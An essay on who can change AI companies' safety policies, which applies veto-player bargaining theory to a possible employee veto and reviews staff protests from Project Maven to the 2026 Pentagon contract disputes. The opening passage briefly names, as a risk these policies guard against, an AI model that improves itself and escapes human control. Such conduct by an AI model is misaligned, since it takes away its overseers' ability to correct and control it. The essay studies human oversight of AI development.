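# Employees and worker board seats as vetoes over changes to AI safety policy

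## Who can change an AI company's safety policy today

The largest AI developers publish safety policies that state which extreme dangers they test their models for, and what they will do, or refrain from doing, when they find them. These dangers include a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, or one that improves itself and escapes human control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. California and the European Union now regulate some of what these policies cover, but some of the promises go further than the law requires, and companies can withdraw promises they made voluntarily.

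Employees are one of the few groups well placed to object when an AI company weakens its safety policy. They see the models before the public does, and the company cannot build anything without them. Many also chose their employer partly for its promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice that set the company apart. Whether staff could stop a change depends first on who currently has to agree to it.

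### One promise, and why outsiders distrust it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a typical commitment. A model reaches the "High" capability threshold if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it could create unprecedented new ones. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

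OpenAI's safety policy sets a condition under which the company will not take a certain action, but someone has to decide whether its safeguards are sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership makes the final decision, as OpenAI explained when it introduced the two thresholds.

The same leadership can change the promise itself. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework so that it could consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". Experts were split over the update, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it. But the update made OpenAI's promise depend on what competitors release, and nobody outside the company had to agree to the change.

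A policy change is a loosening if it lets the company do something that the earlier version forbade or delayed, and a tightening if it does the opposite. Many revisions are neither, or both. Anthropic put nine versions of its policy into force between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The April 2026 version tightened the policy by giving an outside trust new powers over the review of the company's risk reports. The May 2025 version was a loosening, because it dropped sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that one security standard had to stop. Anthropic (2026) describes that change as a minor revision, and it may have been.

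### Who proposes, who approves, who only hears about it

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes, and the board of directors approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

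The trust has only a consultative role in changes to the policy, but the same document gives it a veto over one kind of Risk Report. Anthropic publishes these reports to assess the dangers of its models and explain why it went ahead despite them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve them. If a major part of the case for going ahead is that other developers' systems pose the same dangers anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, also highlights this safeguard.

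OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document covering the company's duties under Californian and European law, sets out an amendment procedure. OpenAI (2026) says that its separate Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, so the procedure does not govern every change that matters. The Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and certain named officers, such as the head of preparedness and the general counsel, may propose updates. The legal department runs the process. OpenAI then presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It does so "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for approval. OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days after the update.

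The committee has a stronger power under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the memorandum explicitly authorizes the committee to require changes to safety procedures, and even to halt the release of a model that meets the company's own thresholds. On paper, the committee could undo a loosening of the policy or block a release that follows from it, but a change stands unless the committee acts. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not.

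Google DeepMind answers to its parent company, Alphabet. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework gave internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council the job of approving plans for handling a dangerous model. That rule covers how the framework is applied and doesn't specify whose consent Google would need to rewrite it.

### What staff can do inside the company

Neither Anthropic's amendment rules nor OpenAI's published procedure gives employees a vote or requires the company to consult them. Employees do have information and a right to complain.

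Anthropic has put more of its employees' role in writing than most companies have. It shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones with all staff who hold regular clearance. It collects internal feedback on each draft and sends it with the report to the board and the trust. Staff can complain anonymously about suspected breaches of the policy and choose among several recipients, including at least one executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command. If the complaint concerns that officer, the recipients must include a board member. The board hears about all these complaints every quarter. Anthropic also promises to protect the people who make them, and not to bind current or former staff to contracts that would discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy for employees in 2024.

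These channels are worth having, but they exist to catch noncompliance, meaning conduct that breaks the current policy. The board doesn't break the policy by approving a looser one. An employee who thinks the new version is reckless can object, but the company owes them at most a hearing.

The company can also change these channels. Until July 2026, every employee with regular clearance was entitled to read the unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic then limited guaranteed access to 200 people, saying that some material had become too sensitive to circulate in a fast-growing company. That may well be a sound security decision, but most of the workforce now judges the company's risks from a redacted version, and employees had no vote on this change either.

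Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market flotation on 19 November, describes a special class of shares for employees other than the co-founders. These shares pay nothing and carry a vote "only on certain limited matters". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes this to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to guard the company's mission. If he is right, the employee vote concerns who controls the company. It does not extend to the safety policy, whose amendment rule does not mention shareholders.

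### Who chooses the board

Anthropic's board has the final say on the company's safety policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, appoints and removes four of the seven directors. Through a jointly owned company, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Stokel-Walker notes that the founders also helped choose the first trustees.

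The trust cannot vote down a change to the safety policy, but it can replace a majority of the directors who vote on it. This power is real, but slow and drastic to use. Trustees who dislike one paragraph of a new policy would have to decide whether it is worth dismissing directors over. Employees can neither vote down a change nor replace directors.

### The revision of February 2026

The third major version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how these rules work in practice. The old policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), contained "a public commitment not to train or deploy" any model that could cause a catastrophe until Anthropic had safeguards in place to hold the risks at an acceptable level. Anthropic had promised to wait for those safeguards even if its competitors did not.

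Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced that promise with several weaker or conditional ones. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the current text, the two can be far apart. For AI systems that can automate AI research, the policy recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even a team with the backing of a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan at that threshold mostly lists work to do rather than a result to achieve. The company plans to carry out ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of its critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish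 what it finds.

Anthropic's policy still contains some promises to delay, in an appendix. The company will hold back if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. It has not committed to wait in a close race where at least one rival lacks strong safety measures, and says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. Outsiders would probably want a binding promise most in that situation, which the old policy covered.

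Anthropic's reason for giving up the promise is a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if the careful ones stop while the careless ones carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. According to a summary by AI Coachella Valley (2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, similarly told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition. The argument is serious, and somebody who cares only about safety could accept it. But any company in a race can make it at any time, and Anthropic gave up the promise before keeping it would have hurt, conceding that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

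The revision loosened the limits on what Anthropic may do but required it to disclose more. The main additions were Risk Reports every three to six months, outside review of some of them, and a published roadmap of safety goals on which Anthropic grades itself.

According to the same summary, Amodei and the board approved the new version unanimously. The summary mentions no ballot or other approval by staff. Employees may well have drafted and argued over the text, as company experts usually do with such documents, but Anthropic's governance rules did not require their agreement for it to take effect. In the same month, Anthropic gave its staff a broader procedure for reporting breaches, with a new route for informal questions, and aligned it with version 3.0. From then on, training a model without the old policy's safeguards would not have been a breach that employees could report.

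### The same discretion in the other direction

The events of autumn 2026 do not fit a simple story of decline. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how much judgement this involved. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, a non-profit evaluator with access to the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. Anthropic had also revised the threshold's definition in July. Those who interpret a policy can therefore decide a good deal without amending it.

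Anthropic also showed signs of more caution in the same weeks. In an amended prospectus of 2 November, it disclosed that it was considering another update to its policy to preserve human control over AI development, as 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*. On 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary ones "which we hope to formalize over time". Until the company does so, the people who ordered the pause can end it without anyone's consent, just as they needed no consent from staff in February.

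### Leverage and veto

Employees still have some power without a formal vote. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had full legal authority to do so and the staff had no vote, but it could not sustain the decision against a staff revolt and pressure from investors. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety.

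Informal leverage is the power to make a decision damaging for those who take it, without any legal right to block it. How much it achieves depends on how many people join in, how hard they are to replace, and how badly management wants the thing they oppose. Management can always accept the damage and go ahead. With a veto, if someone whose consent is required withholds it, the old policy stays in force no matter how much damage management would accept to change it. Political scientists call a person or body with this power a veto player. At Anthropic, the board is a veto player but the workforce is not. Under a staff consent rule, a change to the safety policy would take effect only if employees or their representatives approved it. The unanimous vote of February 2026 would not have been enough under such a rule, and version 2.2 would have remained in force until the staff agreed to give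 it up.

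## What a staff veto would and would not do

Political scientists have a well-developed theory of what happens when one more person or body must agree to a change. George Tsebelis created it to compare countries, where presidents who can reject laws and coalition partners who can bring down a government make change harder. The theory is easy to apply to a company where management writes the safety policy, the board approves it, and staff might one day have to approve it too.

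Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, assumes that each veto player has an ideal policy and likes other policies less the further they lie from it. The status quo stays in force unless the players agree on another policy, and its winset is the set of policies they all prefer to it. Nothing can change if the winset is empty, and only small changes can pass if it is small, so Tsebelis uses its size to measure how stable a policy is.

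Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it, whatever the new player wants. Any policy that all n + 1 players prefer to the status quo is also one that the original n prefer, so the new winset must lie within the old one.

The winset contains every policy that could pass. Which one does pass depends on who writes the proposal. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) uses the term "agenda setter" for a player who can make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The agenda setter proposes the policy it likes best from the winset. Anthropic's management is the agenda setter because it proposes the changes to the company's safety policy.

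Evidence from governments supports the basic prediction. In the same book, Tsebelis finds that parliamentary democracies with many veto players pass significant laws on working time and working conditions less often than those with one or few, especially when those players disagree sharply. In *Changing the Rules* (2025), Tsebelis uses data from more than 100 democracies to argue that constitutional amendments are rare and minor only in countries with strict amendment rules. Some researchers instead think the written rules hardly matter. None of these studies looks at companies, where management may hire and pay the people who hold the veto.

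### A worked example

Suppose safety policies are scored from 0, which places no limits on the company, to 100, which requires it to stop at the faintest sign of danger. Suppose also that the current policy scores 70, management's ideal policy scores 40, and the board's scores 60. Both think the current policy is too strict, but the board is more cautious than management.

The status quo lies 10 points from the board's ideal, so the board will accept any policy within 10 points of it, from 50 to 70. Management would like 40 but knows the board would refuse, so it proposes 50 and the board accepts. Management ends up 20 points closer to its ideal, while the board is as far from its own as before. (This assumes the board accepts a proposal it likes exactly as much as the status quo. Otherwise management would have to propose slightly more than 50.) Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal set out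 this model of bargaining in 1978, as Miller (2017) notes in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*.

Now give staff a veto as well. If they vote by simple majority on a single scale, the side that the median employee prefers always wins, so one can treat the whole workforce as a single player with the median employee's ideal. (A higher voting threshold, or a change in who votes, would make a different employee decisive.)

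| Staff ideal | Policies staff would accept | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| No staff veto | – | 50 |
| 45 | 20 to 70 | 50 |
| 65 | 60 to 70 | 60 |
| 75 | 70 to 80 | 70 |

If the staff's ideal is 65, management has to stop at 60. Staff don't gain from the change, since 60 is as far from their ideal as 70 was, but they have prevented something worse. The board gets its ideal policy, which it could not get alone because it only votes on what management proposes. Directors who are a little more cautious than their chief executive might therefore have a selfish reason to welcome a staff veto.

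Small differences in staff opinion matter a good deal between 60 and 70, where each extra point of caution raises the resulting policy by two points. A workforce at 61 would hold the policy at 52, and one at 64 would hold it at 58. At 70, staff would block loosening altogether.

Staff at 75 think the current policy, at 70, is too lax. They reject any loosening, and management does not want to propose a tightening, so the policy stays at 70. Staff cannot use their veto to raise it to 75 because they have no power to propose changes. Tsebelis finds the same complaint in Livy's history of Rome, where the tribunes of the common people could protest with their veto while their opponents held the executive power.

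With a staff ideal of 45, the policy falls to 50, just as it would if staff had no veto. Staff would prefer to go lower, but the board would still refuse. Giving a veto to staff who favour release therefore doesn't make loosening easier, because the board must still consent too. So far, the worry that employees are too keen to ship products is a reason to think the veto useless, but not harmful.

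In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) proves a general version of this result, which he calls absorption. On a single scale, a new veto player whose ideal lies between those of existing veto players never changes what can pass. For example, if a proposal would move policy from 70 to 52, the midpoint is 61, so everyone with an ideal below 61 prefers the proposal. Management at 40 and the board at 60 both prefer it, so anyone between them must too. The same proof works for several issues at once if a line or a plane replaces the midpoint.

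He illustrates the rule with the French presidency. The president's power to refuse government decrees makes no difference when he comes from the parliamentary majority, but it mattered when François Mitterrand faced a hostile right-wing majority and refused to sign its decrees. By the same logic, a staff veto would have the most effect at a company whose employees are clearly more cautious than its directors.

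### When staff hold back a tightening

Now suppose the policy scores 40 and one of the company's models causes a serious accident. Afterward, management wants 65 and the board wants 70. Without a staff veto, management would propose 65 and the board would agree. But if staff prefer 45 and can veto every change, they will accept only policies from 40 to 50, so management can tighten the policy only to 50.

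Staff might resist for decent reasons, such as believing that they have already fixed the fault or that stricter rules would delay work they consider valuable. In the model, their reasons don't affect the result. They would block the tightening completely if their ideal were 40 or lower, and would allow the full move to 65 only if their ideal were 52.5 or higher.

A veto over every change protects whatever policy is in force, strict or lax. Tsebelis therefore does not call stability good or bad in itself. Whether people should want the status quo to be hard to change depends on whether they like it.

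A veto over loosening alone removes this problem, because staff consent would be needed to move down the scale but not up it. After the accident, management and the board could go straight to 65 whatever staff thought. In the earlier case, where management wanted to loosen the policy, the results would be the same as those in the table. In a single round of bargaining of this kind, a veto over loosening alone, unlike a veto over all changes, can never leave the policy laxer than it would have been without the veto.

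The advantage is less certain once the players look ahead, because staff who cannot block a tightening can still veto its later reversal. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, study bargaining in which each agreement becomes the next starting point while preferences shift over time. Players disagree more often than they would if the starting point were set outside the negotiation. Even players with very similar preferences can reach complete gridlock if they are patient enough. Dziuda and Loeper use this to explain why legislators may be slow to respond to economic shocks.

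A safety policy could suffer in the same way. Ignoring the board, suppose the policy stands at 50. After an accident, management wants to tighten it to 65 for a year and expects to want 45 after that. Staff want 65 permanently and can veto any loosening. Without the staff veto, management would tighten the policy to 65 and loosen it a year later, but the veto would let staff block that loosening.

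If management tightens the policy, it will be at its ideal this year but 20 points away in every later year. If it leaves the policy at 50, it will be 15 points from its ideal this year and 5 points away in each later year. Over this year and the next two, the distances total 40 points if it tightens and 25 if it does nothing. A management that gives each year equal weight would therefore do nothing, and a veto meant to protect safety would have prevented a year of stricter rules.

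How much this matters depends on how often opinions change. *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* (2018) assumes the same three conditions: several players must consent, each policy becomes the next status quo, and shocks keep changing what the players want. AI safety policies seem to meet all three fairly well, judging by Anthropic's, which has had nine versions in under three years. A company could reduce the problem by adopting emergency measures that expire on a fixed date. The old policy would then return unless the players agreed to an extension, so management would risk less by tightening the policy.

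### Four ways staff power could still favour release

Staff could most directly favour release by vetoing a tightening of the safety policy, as the accident example shows. They would have this power if a consent rule covered "any change to the safety policy", which is probably the simplest wording and sounds neutral.

Staff could also replace a stricter body. In the original example, the board held management to 50. If a vote of staff with an ideal of 45 replaced the board's vote, management could get its full 40, because staff would accept anything down to 20. Tsebelis describes the same effect in national referendums. A leader who can choose the question and put it directly to voters can bypass the legislature and needs only a proposal the voters will accept. In 1969, Charles de Gaulle misjudged what voters would accept and lost his referendum.

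Replacing an existing approval with a staff veto could weaken oversight even if the company kept its board. If a staff vote replaced the Long-Term Benefit Trust's veto over certain Risk Reports at Anthropic, and staff were less strict than the trustees, those reports would become easier to approve. The company could still present the change as giving employees a voice. The safeguard is to require staff consent in addition to all existing approvals.

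Staff approval could make a loosening look legitimate. Each player's ideal is fixed in the model, but directors might reasonably think a change is safer if the people who build the AI systems have voted for it. Suppose a staff vote moves the board's ideal from 60 to 55. The board will now accept anything from 40 to 70, and management gets 40 instead of 50. Staff approval might also make regulators and journalists easier to satisfy. Conversely, a staff vote against a loosening might make a wavering board more likely to reject it, even if the vote had no legal force.

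Power over who runs the company could matter more than any vote on the policy. Tsebelis begins with a single decision maker, who sets policy at their own ideal until a successor moves it to theirs. In the worked example, if staff forced out the board and got one with an ideal of 50, management could again go down to 40. OpenAI's staff helped reverse their board's dismissal of the chief executive in 2023, so this power does not depend on a formal consent rule. Staff could also use it to make the policy more cautious. If they replaced a chief executive who wanted 40 with one who wanted 55, the original board would approve 55.

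### Where the model is too simple

The result that release-minded staff gain nothing from a veto assumes that they vote on each proposal as it comes. Miller shows that a veto holder can do better by committing in advance to reject proposals it would otherwise accept. Suppose the policy scores 70 for strictness, management and the board both want 60, and staff want 40. Normally the policy would move to 60. But staff could announce that they will vote down anything stricter than 50. Management and the board would find 50 no worse than 70, so they might give in, and the policy would end up looser than management wanted.

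This is an exception, and it also applies to a veto over loosening alone. The threat works only if management believes that staff would reject 60, even though they much prefer it to 70. Miller thinks it is unclear how even a president makes such threats credible, and doubts that legislators would keep to a pact to override every veto regardless of their views on the bill. Thousands of employees voting in a secret ballot would probably find it even harder to make such a threat credible, though a union or a small group of elected representatives might manage it.

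Management also knows less about staff preferences than the example assumes. It may propose 60 because it thinks the staff's ideal is 65, when the median employee is actually at 68 and will accept nothing below 66. The proposal then fails, although a smaller change would have passed. Management can return with a better offer, and staff who expect this have a reason to reject the first one. Miller expects repeated bargaining to end between the result that favours the proposer and the one that favours the veto holder, which for staff at 65 means between 60 and 65. The simple model may therefore understate what cautious staff could win.

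Real safety policies cover many things at once, which gives management an advantage that a single scale leaves out. It can package a change that the veto holder dislikes with another that the veto holder badly wants. Anthropic's February 2026 revision relaxed the limits on what the company could do and increased what it had to disclose. Suppose staff want 75 on limits and 70 on disclosure, and the current policy offers 70 and 30. They would refuse any loosening of the limits by itself. But they would accept a package of 60 and 60, because its straight-line distance from their ideal is about 18 points, compared with about 40 for the current policy. Staff might be right to take that deal, but it would still loosen the limits. If their veto covered only loosening, somebody would first have to decide whether the package counted as loosening.

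Management could offer staff something unrelated to safety, such as higher pay, in return for a yes vote. Tsebelis excludes such side deals from his theory because almost any outcome becomes acceptable to players who can trade favours across issues.

Nobody in the example can threaten to leave or to expel anyone else. Slapin (2011), in *Veto Power*, examines what happens when members can make such threats, using treaty negotiations in the European Union. At the Amsterdam negotiations, small countries sceptical of integration got their way most often, even against larger ones, because a treaty needed every member's consent. But Slapin argues that a veto gives this power only when leaving and expulsion are not realistic options. If the others can credibly threaten to exclude a reluctant member, and exclusion would hurt it badly, that member may accept a policy it likes less than the status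 quo.

Employees are easier to exclude than countries. Management could tell staff at 65 that it will move its most advanced work to a subsidiary outside the consent rule unless they approve a policy of 50. Staff who fear losing the work might agree, even though their veto would let them insist on 60. Staff whose departure would damage the company can also threaten to leave, whether or not they have a vote. Cautious employees could use that threat to demand more than their veto alone would secure, and employees who want faster releases could threaten to join a less restrictive rival unless the policy loosens.

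## Petitions and refusals to work, from Project Maven to 2026

Employees who have no vote on a decision can still make it expensive. In Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, a DeepMind researcher describes the method: staff point out the problem and raise the cost of a project until it is no longer worth continuing. Management gives way when

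D + S + H > G

- D is the expected loss from departures. For each employee, take the added chance that the decision makes them leave, multiply it by what losing them would cost, and add up the results.
- S is the expected loss from slower work, through refusals, strikes and the hours staff spend arguing.
- H is the expected loss from failed hiring, when candidates turn the company down or want more money to join.
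- G is what management expects to gain by going ahead instead of giving way. It includes any penalty for giving way, such as a furious customer or a contract that goes to a rival.

All four are management's own estimates, so a threat that management doesn't believe adds nothing to the left side. Job candidates can apply pressure most easily, since someone who declines an offer and explains why adds to H without risking a job.

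The formula also shows why a few people have most of the power. If a decision makes each of 100 engineers 10 percentage points more likely to quit, and replacing each one costs $1 million, it adds $10 million to D. The same increase for one research leader whose departure would cost the company $500 million adds $50 million.

The sums companies pay for top researchers make the second figure plausible. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license the technology of the chatbot startup Character.ai, in a deal that brought the researcher Noam Shazeer back to Google. By June 2026 he was leaving again (Fortune, 2026). *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers has pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Having somewhere else to work also helps. OpenAI's staff could credibly threaten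 to quit in November 2023 because Microsoft was setting up a research team for Altman to lead (Fortune, 2023).

### Why people wait for someone else

Even people with this power seldom use it alone. If it takes ten resignations to change a decision, the first person to resign gives up a job for nothing unless nine others follow. Everyone who shares their view benefits if the company backs down, including those who risked nothing. A petition reduces this problem, because signing is less risky than quitting and each signer can see how many others agree.

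Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to solve this problem in early 2026, when he wanted Google to refuse a military contract without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) recalls thinking that Google would not care if 100 random research engineers quit. He thought ten people who were hard to replace might be enough, or perhaps just Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-lead of its Gemini models.

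Turner posted in an internal discussion channel, noted which colleagues reacted with a heart, and approached them privately because he understood that Google disapproved of organising openly in large channels. Within a day or two he had about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean, and several senior employees had signalled that they would back Dean if he confronted the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Much of this work was meant to keep Dean from feeling that he was acting alone.

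The risk of dismissal discourages employees from acting first, since they would lose their salary and often shares that have not yet vested. Firing a few organisers can also make thousands of their colleagues more cautious, and it does the company little harm if the organisers are easy to replace. Employment contracts can have a similar effect. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind's contract for researchers barred them for life from sharing negative opinions about the company. DeepMind is now looking to amend the clause, after a researcher who resigned made it public.

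### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google joined it in 2017, and most of its employees learned of the work only in early 2018. The contract was worth at least $9 million at first, but leaked emails showed that Google's sales staff hoped for as much as $250 million a year.

In April 2018 employees sent Pichai a letter arguing that Google should not be in the business of war. They asked him to cancel Project Maven and to adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About 4,000 people eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned. IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* also gives the figure of about 4,000 signatures. Around the same time, a group of engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win more sensitive military work, and management postponed the feature.

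On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Six days later Pichai published Google's AI Principles. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", the company promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

Staff got less than they had asked for. Google finished the existing contract instead of cancelling it, and the principles left room for plenty of other military work. But the pledge had consequences. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. (It also lacked some of the required government certifications.)

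Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, says only that staff objections contributed to Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract. Google also faced hostile press coverage and a letter organised by outside academics, and it had a consumer brand to protect. Still, its concessions closely matched the staff letter's two demands and came within two months of it, so it is hard to believe that staff pressure was a minor factor. It helped that the contract was worth only a few million dollars, which, for a company with annual revenue above $100 billion, was not worth losing even a handful of good AI researchers over.

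Amazon and Microsoft later took over the drone work, so the Pentagon still got its software even though the employees had changed what Google did. Staff who block one company from loosening its safety policy could face the same limit, since a rival may release the dangerous model anyway.

### The Nimbus dismissals and the lost pledge

Under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024, employees who wanted Google to drop the contract staged sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine of them. Google kept the contract, fired 28 people the next day and fired more the following week. No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign behind the protest, counted about 50 firings in all. Google said everyone it fired had taken part in the disruption, but the campaign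 said some were bystanders.

The staff were in a weaker position than in 2018 in almost every respect. The contract was over a hundred times larger than Maven's initial value, few of the protesters would be hard for Google to replace, and the company had shown that it would accept bad publicity. Two years later, Turner ruled out sit-ins and strikes for his campaign because he thought Google had probably prepared itself to withstand them.

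On 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote a post announcing new AI Principles that dropped the 2018 pledge's prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Turner describes the new criterion as whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. He objects that this cannot work as a principle, because people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. Hassabis maintains that the principles have not changed.

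Staff complained on internal message boards, and the Alphabet Workers Union, an American group without bargaining rights, protested that Google had consulted neither its employees nor the public. By April about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were reportedly trying to join a union. But no protest on the scale of 2018 followed, and Google did not restore the pledge. The pledge was part of the AI Principles rather than a safety policy, but it was just as voluntary, and Google's leaders could delete it on their own.

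Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked current and former employees why they had lost influence. One was Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven and happens to share the reporter's surname. She pointed to layoffs and cost-cutting, and to management, which had learned from 2018 and made organising harder after Maven by closing many internal mailing lists and Google's internal social network.

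### The Pentagon dispute of 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its contract's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk and telling military contractors to stop using its products.

Staff at rival companies organised before Anthropic's deadline passed. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Dean asking for the same two limits on Gemini (apparently the petition for which Turner later counted 250 names). A separate open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", started with about 225 signatures from Google and OpenAI and had nearly 900 by 10 March. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*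 (2026) noted that the letter could push both companies to draw the same line as Anthropic. Workers at Amazon and Microsoft wrote similar letters, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*.

The joint letter cleverly asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together", as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Part of G, a company's gain from accepting a disputed contract, comes from keeping the contract from its rivals. If its rivals refuse too, that part of G disappears, and much less staff pressure is enough to make the company refuse.

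On 27 February, Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) described how OpenAI hoped to enforce limits similar to Anthropic's, but OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day. Staff protested, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, resigned. Altman then apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

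OpenAI's staff had asked the company to refuse, but it signed a contract with some limits. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought the contract seemed to rule out certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published only a small part of the text. It is hard to credit even that concession to the employees alone. OpenAI was losing customers to the boycott, and Altman had just publicly endorsed Anthropic's position, so he would have had an embarrassing contradiction to fix even if employees had said nothing.

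The contest at Google lasted two months longer. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body under the chief scientist. Management could have overruled the body, but would have had to disclose doing so in a yearly report to all AI employees. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, but Turner never received an evaluation from them. In March, Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. In April, over 600 Google employees, including about 20 directors and vice presidents who signed openly, asked Pichai to reject all classified work.

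Google signed anyway, and the news broke on 27 April. The contract says Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers read this as an aspiration that the Pentagon need not follow. Bullock reads the contract as also requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

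Before it failed, the staff campaign may have made the Pentagon more hesitant to rely on Google. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to do so because Google had withdrawn from Maven, and that the court brief had added to their doubts. Employees can lower G by making customers wonder whether the company will deliver. Turner claims only that he may have increased the Pentagon's hesitation.

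Employee pressure worked in 2018 but failed in 2026, partly because Google had much stronger reasons to accept the deal. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and the government had just shown what could happen to a company that refused. Turner adds that Google's exposure to antitrust cases gave it more reason to keep the administration happy. Employee pressure was also weaker. The open letter drew about 1,000 names, a quarter of the Maven total, although the company was roughly twice as large. Many employees didn't know about the deal because Google never announced it internally.

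The inequality may also be the wrong explanation. Google's leaders had already shown that they no longer objected to this kind of work when they removed the weapons pledge in 2025, and they might have signed almost regardless of who threatened to leave. The case doesn't settle this because the most valuable employees never seem to have made that threat. Turner infers from the lack of binding limits that Dean did not. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that Dean did leave in August, on the day Hassabis gave up the chief executive's title, but there is no public evidence that the contract was the reason.

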